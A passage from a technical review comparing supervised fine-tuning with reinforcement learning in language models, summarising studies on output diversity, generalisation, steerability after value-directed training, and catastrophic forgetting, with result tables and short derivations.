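| Embedding distance | 125M | 0.50 | 0.15 | 0.73 | 0.63 |
| Embedding distance | 6.7B | 0.45 | 0.06 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| NLI | 125M | 0.26 | −1.08 | 0.35 | 0.05 |
| NLI | 6.7B | 0.06 | −1.54 | 0.32 | 0.32 |

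Sixteen identical copies of a summary would have an EAD of about 1/16, or 0.06, so the largest RLHF model was writing almost the same summary every time for a given input. Its NLI score also fell sharply, unlike the LLaMa model's.

The evidence that RLHF makes a model's responses to different prompts more alike is much weaker. Kirk and colleagues describe their result as the first rigorous demonstration of this effect, but the difference was small in LLaMa 7B and zero on all three measures in the largest OPT model.

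All of these comparisons start from the SFT model, so they measure the variety PPO removed, not what SFT had already removed from the pretrained model. *Attributing Model Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models*, a study from EleutherAI, tracked variety through each step of such a pipeline and found that SFT and reward-based training had different effects on the variety of next-token predictions and of complete outputs. Released checkpoints show in more detail how much variety each stage removes.

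Kirk and colleagues describe their findings as a trade-off between generalisation and variety, and suspect that current methods make it worse than necessary. Best-of-16 supports that suspicion. It chooses from 16 draws from the SFT model, so it can make any response at most 16 times as likely as it was under SFT. A summary that the SFT model writes once in a million attempts remains very rare. Best-of-16 therefore cannot collapse onto one wording as the largest OPT model did, yet it produced better summaries than RLHF. In LLaMa 7B, its across-input diversity was also similar to SFT's or higher, in both wording and embedding distance. However, it requires generating 16 responses for every one that the user sees.

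### A stronger penalty made the model narrower

Kirk and colleagues trained LLaMa 7B with the KL penalty coefficient β set to 0.01, 0.05, 0.5 and 1, and found that higher penalties gave lower per-input diversity and generally worse summaries. In theory, a stronger penalty should instead restore some of the SFT model's variety, because the optimum of KL-penalised RL approaches the reference model as β grows.

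The exact optimum cannot explain this. At the optimum, a one-point advantage in reward multiplies a summary's relative probability by e²⁰ (about 485 million) when β = 0.05, but by only 2.7 when β = 1. Unless typical differences in reward were much larger than a point, the optimum at β = 1 would keep most of the SFT model's variety. The strongly penalised runs must have ended far from their optimum, as did GX-Chen and colleagues' runs on the choice between 1 and 2.

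Kirk and colleagues do not explain the result, but the make-up of the penalty suggests one possibility. The KL divergence has two parts,

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}) = -H(\pi) - \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y),$$

where H(π) is the policy's entropy. Lowering the divergence means keeping the entropy high while writing text that the reference model finds likely. If noisy updates raise the likelihood more effectively than they protect the entropy, the policy will drift towards the SFT model's most typical summaries, and a larger β will strengthen the drift. Checking how likely the SFT model finds the summaries from each run would test this idea.

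Whatever the cause, increasing β is not a dependable way to preserve variety in PPO.

### Whether supervised fine-tuning memorises

Kirk and colleagues found only a modest advantage for RLHF on most unfamiliar inputs. Tianzhe Chu and colleagues made a much stronger claim in the title of their 2025 paper, *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*. They trained models on text and visual tasks, then changed the tasks' instructions or appearance. According to the summary by Lin, Sang and colleagues in *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization* (2025), SFT did well on the original tasks but often failed on the changed ones, while RL that started from an SFT checkpoint did better.

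One of the tasks was General Points, a card game in which the player combines four numbers to make 24. Jacks, queens and kings all counted as 10 during training, but the prompt could give them other values at test time. Lin and colleagues repeated this experiment and added Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. They trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 10,000 solved card hands and, separately, on 3,981 correct Sokoban moves.

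SFT failed much as Chu and colleagues had reported. The trained Qwen model solved 98% of ordinary Sokoban puzzles but none when the prompt used different names for the moves, such as 1 for up and 2 for down.

Lin and colleagues then gave the model prompts with the new names but scored its moves by the old ones. It solved 93% of these puzzles, so it could still play Sokoban but was ignoring the new names. The names had never changed during training, so the model could predict every answer without using that part of the prompt. Early in training it had mostly used whatever names the prompt gave, but it stopped doing so as training continued.

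To fix this, Lin and colleagues replaced the names of the four moves with random words in each training example and stated their meanings in the prompt. They also tried demonstrations with worked reasoning instead of bare answers. The table gives Qwen's success rates in Sokoban. The training puzzles had one box on a six-by-six grid, and the harder puzzles had a ten-by-ten grid, two boxes or both.

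| Training | Ordinary puzzles | Renamed moves (mean of three versions) | Larger grid | Two boxes | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT, bare answers | 98% | 0% | 64% | 35% | 19% |
| SFT, varied prompts | 91% | 88% | 53% | 33% | 9% |
| SFT, worked reasoning | 100% | 58% | 53% | 57% | 28% |
| SFT, varied prompts and worked reasoning | 100% | 98% | 74% | 58% | 40% |
| RL | 90% | 67% | 34% | 36% | 10% |

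Varied prompts almost eliminated failures on renamed moves but did not help with harder puzzles. Worked reasoning helped most in puzzles with two boxes. In General Points, combining the two raised Qwen's success from 61% to 96% on ordinary hands, and from 2% to 84% on hands with numbers larger than any in training. RL reached 93% and 69% on the same two tests. RL did better than the combined SFT method in only one test, Llama's five-card hands, where RL solved 37% and the combined method solved 23%.

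These results are strong evidence against the idea that the SFT loss itself makes a model memorise. They are weaker evidence that SFT is as good as RL, because SFT depended on worked reasoning that RL had helped to produce. Lin and colleagues first trained Qwen3-8B models with RL on the same tasks, then sampled 16 attempts at each problem from those models and kept the correct ones.

SFT also had an advantage in its prompts, since the RL runs apparently used the fixed wording. When SFT used fixed wording and worked reasoning, it averaged 58% with renamed moves, below RL's 67%. Llama also trained poorly with RL, solving only 43% of ordinary Sokoban puzzles afterwards, compared with 99% after SFT with worked reasoning. Lin and colleagues chose each method's best checkpoint by its average on these same tests, so all the scores are somewhat inflated.

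### Which demonstrations generalise

Another reply concerns the amount of data, since in most comparisons SFT sees one correct solution to each problem while RL sees many attempts. Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, trained Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics and tested it on five mathematics benchmarks and twelve others in subjects such as science and planning. GRPO raised the average mathematics score from 42.7 to 50.9 and the average on the other benchmarks from 33.8 to 43.8.

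The first experiment used two SFT datasets with one correct solution per problem. Qwen3-14B, a larger model, wrote 15,607 solutions for one dataset, and the RL-trained version of Qwen2.5-7B wrote 14,512 for the other. Training on either dataset brought mathematics scores to about RL's level. Neither dataset matched RL on the other benchmarks, but the RL-trained model's solutions gave better results there than the larger model's. The best mixture took 70% of its solutions from the RL-trained model and 30% from the larger one. Solutions from a source close to the student model therefore helped, as did a moderate share of less familiar ones.

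Hou and colleagues next matched the number of attempts. GRPO had used eight attempts per problem, about 138,000 in total, of which about 39,000 were correct. SFT on 39,000 correct solutions came close to RL on the other benchmarks, and adding about 98,000 incorrect solutions brought SFT level with RL or slightly ahead. They suggest that many of the incorrect solutions contain useful correct steps. When 90% of this larger dataset came from the RL-trained model and 10% from Qwen3-14B, SFT did better than RL.

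Some of these gains may come from learning to present an answer in the expected form. On MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test where most questions have ten options, the original model scored 9.2%, about what random guessing would give. RL raised this to 45.7%, while SFT on one Qwen3-14B solution per problem lowered it to 1.1%. A model that had forgotten the facts would still guess right about a tenth of the time, so the 1.1% score probably means that the grader could not find an answer in most responses. MMLU-Pro accounts for three of the ten points that RL gained on average across the twelve benchmarks. Learning to follow an answer format is useful, but less impressive than transferring mathematical reasoning to other subjects would be.

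Hou and colleagues think that larger datasets help because they contain more unusual ways of solving problems. They used another language model to label the methods in each solution and found 138, most of them rare. Datasets with more solutions per problem covered more of the rare methods, and models trained on these datasets used those methods more often in other subjects. But dataset size and the number of methods increased together, so this analysis does not establish which caused the improvement.

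A theorem about a very small transformer supports the idea. Each question has K correct answers, and each answer has its own cue in the prompt. One answer is common in the demonstrations and the rest are rare. At test time, the prompt contains only one of the cues, so only the matching answer is correct. After a single large update, RL succeeds whichever cue appears. SFT succeeds if the matching answer made up at least 1/log K of the demonstrations for that question, but is right at most half the time if that share was 1/K or less. With K = 1,000, these thresholds are about 14% and 0.1%.

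The theorem favours RL because it assumes that the model starts with nearly equal probability on all correct answers, and RL keeps them equal. This assumption, like the one in Liang and colleagues' theorem, is unrealistic for a pretrained model. RL would reinforce such a model's common methods most and might neglect rare ones, as SFT does.

Together with Lin and colleagues' results, these experiments show that well-chosen demonstrations can make SFT generalise about as well as RL on these tasks. The most effective demonstrations came largely from RL-trained models, however, so this approach still relies on RL.

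### Training towards one side of a disagreement

Good generalisation is not always welcome, because a model trained towards one side of a value disagreement may apply that side to new topics too. In their steerability experiments, Dierking and colleagues tested this with 2,953 everyday questions, each with two reasonable answers. The questions cover six dimensions of cultural values:

- deference to authority or an equal voice
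- individual or group interests
- predictability or flexibility
- competition or care
- long-term or short-term benefits
- indulgence or restraint

The researchers trained a separate copy of each model towards each end of each dimension, for twelve runs per set-up. They used SFT on Llama-3.1, Gemma-4 and GPT-4.1 mini, RLHF only on Llama-3.1, and DPO only on GPT-4.1 mini. Training included no questions about work or family.

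The table gives averages for Llama-3.1 on held-out questions. "Recognition" is the share of questions on which the model correctly identifies which answer expresses each side. The last column shows results after extra SFT on recognition questions alone.

| Measure | Before training | After SFT | After recognition training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default answer favours the trained side | 50% | 100% | 90% |
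| Steerable to both sides | 88% | 0.9% | 95% |
| Recognition of both sides | 76% | 11% | 94% |

Most of the steerability was gone after 48 of roughly 1,400 updates, when it had fallen to 27%. Results for work and family questions were almost the same as for familiar topics. In a repeat with 719 political survey questions, the default reached 93% while steerability fell only from 46% to 31%, partly because the original model was already hard to steer.

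The loss was much smaller when the models wrote their own answers. A language model rated how far each answer followed an instruction to take the untrained side, from 1 for arguing the opposite to 7 for full compliance. Llama's average fell from 6.28 to 5.12, still above the midpoint of 4. Some checkpoints chose the trained option in almost every multiple-choice question, whatever the instruction, but could still argue for the other side in prose. Since all the training used multiple-choice questions, part of the fall in the table is probably specific to that format.

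RLHF also shifted the default, by an amount that depended on β, the weight of the KL penalty. The trained side was the default on 52% of questions at β = 0.2, 69% at 0.05, 90% at 0.02 and 92% at 0.001 (Dierking and colleagues report these settings as 1/β). The theory predicts this kind of change. For a reward difference of 0.3, typical of their reward models, the optimal policy multiplies the odds of the favoured answer by about 4.5 at β = 0.2 and by more than three million at β = 0.02.

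They also trained reward models on artificial populations whose members disagreed. When 75% of the preferences favoured one side, the default reached 93% at β = 0.001, within a point of the result for a unanimous population. With a 55% majority, it reached 70%. A 75% majority in the preference data can therefore become a nearly universal default.

DPO shifted the default almost completely at every setting, but steerability depended heavily on the penalty, β. Fewer than 25% of questions remained steerable at β = 0.05, compared with more than 80% at β = 2. A developer can therefore train a strong default without losing much steerability.

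All three methods narrowed the default and reduced steerability, but the results can't be used to rank them, because the amounts of training pressure are not comparable, each setting had a single run, and only Llama received both SFT and RLHF. Llama's own written answers were less steerable after RLHF (between 4.30 and 5.50, averaged over both sides) than after SFT (5.85), but RLHF also damaged the models more generally. At β = 0.1, the model gave 13% of its probability to the two answer letters, compared with over 90% before training, and 31% of its written answers were malformed.

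The design also removed the usual differences between SFT and RL. With only two permitted answers, Dierking and colleagues could calculate the expected reward exactly, so their RLHF did not use on-policy samples. Their SFT on Llama and Gemma compared the two answers directly and lowered the probability of the rejected one, which gave it the negative feedback that SFT usually lacks. The two objectives also had nearly the same optimum, because the reward always favoured the side shown in the demonstrations and the penalty was weak. The similar results are therefore unsurprising and provide little evidence about how on-policy sampling affects steerability.

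### Overtraining in RL with verifiable rewards

Longer training tended to make the models in these experiments less responsive to their prompts. In *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) argue that too much training is also why RL with verifiable rewards narrows the range of a model's solutions. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on about 7,500 mathematics problems for 20 epochs, with eight attempts per problem and no KL penalty.

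Accuracy on new problems levelled off at around 72% after about five epochs, while success on the training problems kept rising, from 69% to 77%. On two harder benchmarks, MinervaMath and OlympiadBench, the last 15 epochs raised average pass@1 only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256, the share of problems solved at least once in 256 attempts, fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

The argument rests on how quickly pass@k levels off. If a model solves a problem with probability p, its chance of at least one success in k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^k. A small increase in p raises this chance at the rate

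$$\frac{d}{dp}\left[1-(1-p)^k\right] = k(1-p)^{k-1}.$$

At p = 1/8, or one success in eight training attempts, pass@256 differs from 1 by about 10⁻¹⁵. Further training on such a problem can make the model more reliable but cannot noticeably raise its pass@256, and the training can still concentrate probability on solutions the model already favours. By the end of training, problems solved in seven or eight of eight attempts made up 64% of the training weight, up from 16%.

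One success in eight may be luck, so the true p may be much lower than 1/8. Chen, Zheng and colleagues allow for this by averaging over the values of p that could have produced the observed result. For k = 256, the expected benefit of raising p is still about 32 times as large for a problem with no successes as for a problem with one.

They tested the idea by training only on problems with a particular number of successful attempts. Training only on problems with no successful attempts raised pass@256 above the original model's on both benchmarks. Training on problems with more successes tended to cause larger declines. When every attempt fails, there is no correct solution to reinforce, so the gain came entirely from making observed errors less likely. Ordinary GRPO would learn nothing from these problems, because the rewards for all eight attempts are equal.

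Chen, Zheng and colleagues followed problems that the original model had failed in all 256 attempts, and found that some became solvable during ordinary RL. The model lost the ability to solve a larger number of other problems, so pass@256 still fell. This complicates the common argument that a fall in pass@256 is evidence that RL only makes a model better at choosing among solutions it could already find.

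Some of the new successes could be luck. A model that solves a problem once in 500 attempts on average has a 60% chance of failing 256 times in a row, and might then succeed in a later test without having learned anything. The restricted training runs are better evidence of a real gain because they raised the total number of problems solved, rather than gaining some and losing others.

This explanation may not account for every loss of variety. The experiments used one training set and models of about 7 billion parameters, and pass@256 measures variety only indirectly. Stopping training early would also not have prevented the rapid loss of steerability that Dierking and colleagues observed. The training curves for RL on mathematics still give a practical reason to track pass@k at large k as well as accuracy, because variety can keep falling long after accuracy stops improving.

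## Controlled experiments on forgetting

At 175 billion parameters, InstructGPT's plain PPO model lost more of its other abilities than the SFT model did. Several groups have since compared the two methods on newer models, using rewards that a program can check. They found that RL caused less forgetting than SFT, often by a wide margin, but they disagree about why.

### Comparing models that have learned the same amount

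A model may forget less because it learned less, so a fair test must compare models that perform equally well on the new task. Shenfeld and colleagues trained dozens of models to make this comparison. In three experiments, they trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a small instruction-following model, on mathematics problems, chemistry questions or the use of software tools. In a fourth, they trained OpenVLA, a 7-billion-parameter model that controls a robot arm, to pick up a can in a simulator.

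The SFT runs needed demonstrations. For mathematics, DeepSeek R1, a much larger reasoning model, attempted each problem up to 16 times, and the researchers kept one attempt with the right final answer. This produced solutions for 96% of the problems. GPT-4o wrote the chemistry solutions in the same way. For the robot, an older control model supplied ten successful attempts from each of 100 starting positions.

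For the language models, the researchers list 80 combinations of settings for SFT and 10 for RL. They plotted each model's accuracy on the new task against its performance on the six unrelated benchmarks and identified the frontier, the set of models that no other model beat on both measures. They drew their curves using only models within two points of the frontier, so that a single run with a badly chosen learning rate could not determine the result.

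RL's curve was almost flat, meaning that accuracy on the new task rose with little change on the old benchmarks. SFT's curve fell, most steeply in mathematics, where even small gains came with large losses. In chemistry and tool use, models trained with SFT kept some of their older abilities while new-task accuracy was modest, but lost them quickly as it rose further. When Shenfeld and colleagues repeated the chemistry SFT runs with 7 and 14 billion parameters, the models started with higher benchmark scores but showed the same trade-off. They did not repeat the RL runs at those sizes.

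A benchmark score can fall because a model has changed how it formats answers, so the researchers also examined the models' internal representations. They fed in random Wikipedia paragraphs and checked whether each model still represented the same paragraphs as similar to one another. On a scale where 1 means no change, the RL model scored 0.94 and an SFT model with similar chemistry accuracy scored 0.56. The SFT model had changed in more than its answer format, although this measure does not show which abilities the change affected.

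### Distance from the starting model

Shenfeld and colleagues wanted to know what predicts forgetting, but finding out takes far more training runs than are practical with language models, so they built a small version of the problem called ParityMNIST. A small network is given an image of a handwritten digit and must output any digit of the same parity. For an image of a 4, the answers 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8 are all correct, much as a prompt can have many good responses. The researchers first trained the network on 500 images from this task and 500 from FashionMNIST, a dataset of clothing pictures. They then fine-tuned it on only the digits and measured forgetting as the loss of accuracy on clothing.

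RL rewarded any label of the right parity, while SFT trained on specific labels that had the right parity but were otherwise arbitrary. In one version of SFT, every even digit had the label 0 and every odd digit the label 1. In another, even digits had the label 0 or 4 at random, and odd digits 1 or 5. Varying the learning rate and including checkpoints from the middle of training gave about 500 networks for each method.

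The two SFT versions had different trade-offs between learning and forgetting. But when the researchers plotted forgetting against KL(π₀‖π), the divergence between the starting and trained networks on the digit images, all the methods fell on one curve, which explained 96% of the variation in forgetting (R² = 0.96). Changes in the network's weights explained between 34% and 58%, depending on the measure, and changes in its internal activations explained 52% to 55%. In the language models, the fit to KL divergence was weaker (R² = 0.71), which Shenfeld and colleagues attribute to noise in their estimates of divergence and accuracy.

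A close fit does not prove that distance causes forgetting, because both grow during training. A better test is to give SFT labels that keep the network close to its starting point. For each image, the researchers calculated an "oracle", the always-correct distribution nearest to the starting network's output. This is the starting network's output with the wrong labels removed, like the filtered model in the three-answer example.

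SFT on the oracle's labels forgot less than RL did. The loss function had not changed, so SFT's greater forgetting in the other runs must have come from the labels. RL may have forgotten more than SFT on the oracle's labels because policy gradient favours whichever correct answer is already most common, as in Sinha and colleagues' equation, and so ends slightly farther from the starting network than the oracle does. The oracle keeps the starting network's proportions among correct labels, so in this small problem the policy that forgets least also preserves the existing variety.

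Shenfeld and colleagues also used an RL-trained network to label the images, then trained a fresh copy of the starting network on those labels with SFT. The copy matched the RL-trained network on both digits and clothing, within noise. They ran this test only on the small networks.

They also checked a rival explanation, that RL forgets less because it changes only a small share of a model's parameters. They traced this pattern to bfloat16, a low-precision number format that rounds away very small updates. With a more precise format, RL changed parameters throughout the model and performed just as well.

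### On-policy samples and negative feedback

Shenfeld and colleagues tested whether on-policy data or negative feedback keeps RL close to the starting model by comparing GRPO and SFT on the chemistry task with two methods that each have only one of these features. 1–0 REINFORCE, which is on-policy but has no negative feedback, had about the same trade-off as GRPO. SimPO, which has negative feedback but uses outside responses, behaved like SFT. The two on-policy methods also reached a given accuracy with a smaller KL divergence than SFT and SimPO.

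This is fairly direct evidence that on-policy sampling matters more than negative feedback, but it comes from a single task. In addition, the bad responses used in SimPO training came from another model. Qwen might rarely have made the same mistakes, so learning to avoid them may have been a weak test of negative feedback.

Chen and colleagues reached the same conclusion with more models and tasks. Their simulation with two bell curves also suggested that RL can move one behaviour while leaving another in place. In the experiments, they trained Llama and Qwen models of 1 to 8 billion parameters on one of three targets: IFEval (following instructions in ways a program can check), MMLU, or Countdown (combining given numbers to reach a total). For SFT, they used demonstrations written by Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct and kept only the correct ones.

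In the table, "gain" is the rise in accuracy on the target task, in percentage points. "Drop" is the average fall on the other tasks (the two remaining targets, a mathematics benchmark and two safety tests). A negative drop means that the other scores improved on average.

| Model | Target | SFT gain | SFT drop | REINFORCE gain | REINFORCE drop | GRPO gain | GRPO drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
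| Llama 8B | IFEval | 25.2 | 27.8 | 17.8 | 7.7 | 18.4 | 3.4 |
| Llama 8B | MMLU | 11.1 | 38.5 | 8.6 | −0.1 | 14.6 | −0.2 |
| Llama 8B | Countdown | 25.5 | 36.4 | 7.5 | −0.8 | 60.4 | −0.5 |
| Qwen 7B | IFEval | 24.2 | 5.6 | 5.7 | 2.9 | 17.0 | 0.2 |
| Qwen 7B | MMLU | 9.4 | 14.6 | 6.4 | −0.6 | 8.4 | 0.2 |
| Qwen 7B | Countdown | 10.4 | 29.2 | 11.9 | −0.1 | 29.2 | −0.3 |

GRPO never lost more than 3.4 points, while SFT lost between 5.6 and 38.5. On IFEval, SFT also learned more than GRPO, which may account for some of its extra forgetting there. That doesn't explain the result on Countdown, where GRPO gained more than twice as much as SFT and lost nothing.

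Two ablations (experiments that remove or replace part of a method) tested which features of GRPO were responsible for the low forgetting. Removing the KL penalty made little difference except when Llama models trained on IFEval. The other ablation replaced GRPO with REINFORCE, an older algorithm that multiplies each update by the raw reward instead of an advantage. A wrong answer earns 0 and so contributes nothing to the reward part of the update, which makes the method nearly identical to 1–0 REINFORCE. Chen and colleagues conclude that the advantage mainly affects how much a model learns, and that on-policy data accounts for the low forgetting.

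The MMLU results fit that conclusion well. The Countdown result for Llama is a weaker test because REINFORCE learned little there. The IFEval results fit less well. With REINFORCE, Qwen lost about half a point on other tasks for every point it gained on IFEval, compared with less than a quarter of a point with SFT and almost nothing with GRPO. On IFEval, the advantage estimate seems to have helped with retention as well as learning.

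### Why fresh responses matter

Chen and colleagues found that on-policy data sampled once from the starting model was not enough to prevent forgetting. Their method, Self-SFT, takes little compute: it samples responses before training, keeps the correct ones and runs ordinary SFT on them. They drew five responses to each prompt and trained for two epochs. After training on MMLU, the 1-billion-parameter Llama lost 34.6 points on the other tasks with Self-SFT, compared with 28.9 with SFT on the larger model's demonstrations and 0.3 with GRPO. Reducing Self-SFT's learning rate tenfold reduced the forgetting, but the model then failed to reach the same accuracy on the target task, even with more epochs.

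Iterative-SFT samples a new set of responses from the current model at the start of each epoch. On IFEval and MMLU, with Qwen models of 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, it matched or beat ordinary SFT's accuracy and caused little or no forgetting. SFT on responses saved throughout an RL run gained slightly less than RL and forgot slightly more.

Self-SFT's failure is surprising given the ParityMNIST results, because its data comes from the same kind of distribution as the oracle there, which was the starting network's own output with the errors removed. One reason for the difference is probably the number of possible answers. A digit has five correct labels, so labels sampled across many similar images approximate the whole distribution well. A written answer can be worded in vastly more ways, and the training data contains at most five of them. Repeated training makes those texts much more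 likely than before, which moves the model away from the distribution they came from. After MMLU training, the small Llama's KL divergence from its starting point was 39.3 with Self-SFT and 4.1 with GRPO.

Fresh samples largely avoid this problem. If responses come from the current policy π, the average SFT update over all of them is zero:

$$\sum_y \pi(y\mid x)\,\nabla \log \pi(y\mid x) = \nabla \sum_y \pi(y\mid x) = 0,$$

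because the probabilities always sum to one. Each sample makes its own wording more likely, and on average these pushes cancel. If training keeps only the set S of correct responses, what remains is

$$\sum_{y\in S} \pi(y\mid x)\,\nabla \log \pi(y\mid x) = \nabla\, \pi(S\mid x).$$

The average RL update therefore only raises the total probability of a correct answer, and it is zero on prompts that the model always gets right. SFT on a fixed set of responses keeps pushing the model towards their exact wording even when it already answers the prompt correctly.

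Iterative-SFT is a compromise, since its responses become slightly out of date during each epoch. It is the same as Self-SFT in the first epoch, so the difference between them must arise later, when Self-SFT reuses the same texts. Those texts may do harm because they are repeated or because they come from an outdated version of the model. Drawing new responses from the original model for each epoch would distinguish these causes, but Chen and colleagues do not report such a run. Refreshed data also has the advantage of including problems that the model has only just learned to solve.

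Their measurements only partly support the account based on KL divergence. Across two small models and three target tasks, GRPO always had the smallest divergence and the smallest drop, as Shenfeld and colleagues would predict. Between Self-SFT and ordinary SFT, however, the model with the larger divergence forgot more in only two of the six cases. The Qwen model trained on MMLU, for example, lost 14.0 points at a divergence of 3.0 with Self-SFT, and 11.9 points at a divergence of 9.2 with ordinary SFT. Chen and colleagues estimated each divergence from 100 examples, so some of these reversals could be noise. Still, KL divergence seems better at predicting whether RL or SFT will forget more than at predicting which of two SFT datasets will cause more forgetting.

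### Selective updates

Lai, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Naturally Mitigates Forgetting in Continual Post-Training*, studied a harder case, in which a model learns several tasks one after another. They used Qwen2.5-VL-7B-Instruct, a model that accepts both images and text, and seven sets of questions about images, on subjects ranging from school science to medical slides.

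After all seven tasks, the SFT model's accuracy on the first one, ScienceQA, had fallen from 95.2% to 76.1%. The GRPO model's had fallen from a peak of 95.6% to 93.0%. Averaged over the tasks, the final score was below the best score during training by 10.4 points for SFT and 2.3 points for GRPO. SFT also lowered the model's score on MMLU-Pro, a text benchmark, from 47.5% to 30.6%. Training on all seven tasks at once lowered that score by 14.3 points, so learning the tasks in sequence was not the main cause of the drop.

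The comparison does not control for how much each method learned, though. On PathVQA, the medical task, SFT finished at 62.2% and GRPO at 41.3%. Even if all of GRPO's forgetting had happened on that one task, its best score there would have been below 58%. GRPO's learning rate was also a tenth of SFT's.

Removing the KL penalty lowered GRPO's average accuracy on the seven tasks only slightly, from 60.0% to 59.5%. But training became unstable on the last three tasks, and the researchers had to restart it from earlier checkpoints. The model's score on POPE, which tests whether a model reports objects that are not in an image, also fell from 86.6% before training to 74.2% when the model reasoned step by step. GRPO with the penalty raised that score to 88.5%. The penalty was therefore unnecessary for remembering the trained tasks but useful for other abilities.

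In an earlier version of this study's paper, Lai and colleagues argued that an RL update disturbs old knowledge in proportion to the variance of the reward. If a model answers a question correctly with probability p, and the reward is 0 or 1, this variance is p(1 − p). It is at most a quarter, and close to zero when the model nearly always succeeds or nearly always fails. Shenfeld and colleagues describe the study differently, as crediting negative examples for RL's low forgetting.

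That argument has two weaknesses. First, the model also learns less from smaller updates, so a smaller disturbance per update does not by itself give a better trade-off. Second, GRPO divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the rewards, which cancels the variance and makes the average squared advantage 1 for any group of responses that contains both successes and failures.

The 2026 version leaves the theory open and makes the simpler claim that models learn selectively under RL. A model trained with RL learns nothing from a problem when all its attempts fail, while SFT forces it to imitate the solution even when that solution is far beyond its ability. Lai and colleagues suggest that these forced updates accumulate and damage older skills.

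Self-SFT tests this idea because it trains only on problems that the starting model solved at least once in five attempts. The model still forgot badly, so limiting training to problems within its reach is not enough to prevent this. Lai and colleagues' own filtering method had mixed results. Before running GRPO, they removed the problems that the model never solved, and average forgetting over the seven tasks rose from 2.3 to 4.5 points. In a separate test on only the last two tasks, however, training on the filtered problems caused less forgetting than training on a random selection of the same size (0.31 points against 0.80). They report only one run of each kind, so either difference may be due to chance.

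### The source of the training text

Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Why Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Preserves Prior Knowledge Better*, looked for the cause in the training data. They chose jigsaw puzzles because they wanted a task the model could not already do. Each puzzle is a photograph cut into nine squares and shuffled, and the model has to give the correct order. Before training, the 3-billion and 7-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5-VL solved none of the test puzzles. GPT-4o also solved none.

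GRPO needed more than 27,000 steps to learn the task. Its reward gave partial credit for each correctly placed square. Without that credit, a model that never solves a whole puzzle would have had almost nothing to learn from. SFT was much faster, and the researchers tried it with three kinds of data: answers alone, reasoning that GPT-4o wrote after seeing the answer, and correct responses from the GRPO-trained model. The table gives the results for the 7B model, in per cent. RefCOCO tests the model on locating a described object, DocVQA on questions about scanned documents, and MMMU on college-level questions.

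| Test | Before training | GRPO | SFT, bare answers | SFT, GPT-4o's reasoning | SFT, GRPO model's responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jigsaw puzzles | 0 | 75 | 80 | 78 | 81 |
| RefCOCO | 90.0 | 89.4 | 32.9 | 52.5 | 81.4 |
| DocVQA | 94.4 | 94.4 | 67.1 | 92.1 | 93.5 |
| MMMU | 51.3 | 50.0 | 22.4 | 46.1 | 48.8 |
| POPE | 86.2 | 86.0 | 16.3 | 74.1 | 83.1 |

The models learned the puzzles about equally well but forgot very different amounts. SFT on the GRPO model's responses preserved most of what GRPO preserved, except for a loss of almost 9 points on RefCOCO.

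Much of the damage from bare answers was probably a change in format. On object location, the model often replied with a plain list of numbers, as in the jigsaw task, instead of the labelled coordinates the test requires. On MMStar, a set of multiple-choice questions about images, its score fell from 62.8% to zero, far below what guessing would give. The model would still be useless for those tasks, but a little more training might restore its abilities.

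Zhang and colleagues repeated the comparison on text alone, training Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on mathematics. SFT on the GRPO model's responses raised accuracy on the new problems from 32.1% to 53.4%, compared with 49.3% for GRPO. The SFT model's score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, went from 90.1% to 90.3%, and its IFEval score from 80.6% to 80.0%. SFT on GPT-4o's reasoning lowered those two scores to 85.8% and 64.4%. SFT on answers without reasoning lowered the GSM8K score to 21.8%, perhaps because the model had stopped working through problems before answering.

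The explanation starts from how one training example affects another. If a gradient step of size η makes a text u more likely, the log-probability of a different text v changes by approximately

$$\Delta \log \pi(v) \approx \eta\, \bigl\langle \nabla \log \pi(v),\, \nabla \log \pi(u) \bigr\rangle.$$

The brackets denote the inner product of the two gradients, which is positive when training on u and training on v would change the model's parameters in similar ways. Swapping u and v doesn't change the inner product, so if training on u makes v less likely, training on v makes u less likely by the same amount.

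Zhang and colleagues apply this symmetry to pretraining. Under the starting model, the GRPO model's reasoning has much lower perplexity, a score that rises as text becomes less probable, than GPT-4o's reasoning. They infer that learning the old material had already made this style of reasoning more probable. By symmetry, training on the reasoning should make the old material more probable, or at least not much less so. Consistent with this, text representing the model's older knowledge stayed probable during SFT on the GRPO model's responses and became steadily less probable during SFT on GPT-4o's.

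The symmetry holds only for single steps from the same parameters, so the argument works only if the interactions between texts have hardly changed since pretraining. A response can also be probable for reasons unrelated to the abilities that a benchmark tests. Self-SFT is a counterexample to any simple version of the theory. The starting model generated that data, so it must have assigned the data high probability, yet training on it caused severe forgetting.

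The two studies are hard to reconcile completely. Zhang and colleagues' SFT run also went through a fixed set of responses about three times, so repetition alone can't explain why Self-SFT did so badly. RL may have made the GRPO model's responses fairly uniform. If so, one response per puzzle would represent its distribution well, while five responses from a more varied starting model would not. The studies also used different models, tasks and learning rates, any of which could matter. Researchers also disagree about whether SFT's forgetting is largely a result of poor tuning.

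The reasoning in the SFT data did not need to be correct. Zhang and colleagues also stopped RL after one epoch, when the model still solved fewer than 5% of the puzzles. They used its mostly unsuccessful reasoning, with the correct answers attached, for SFT. The new model solved puzzles about as well as the others and kept its older abilities about as well as a model fine-tuned on the fully trained model's responses. Since the reasoning was usually wrong, the wording and style of the data seem to have protected the older abilities.

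### Changes inside the model

*Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (Rojas Nunez, Sawant and colleagues, 2026) compared circuits in models after SFT and RL. A circuit is a group of components that together produce a behaviour. The components in this study were attention heads, which carry information from one token to another. To find a circuit, the researchers gave the model a chemistry question and replaced the activity of some heads with the same heads' activity on an altered question, such as one with the answers swapped. The heads that together changed the model's answer formed the circuit.

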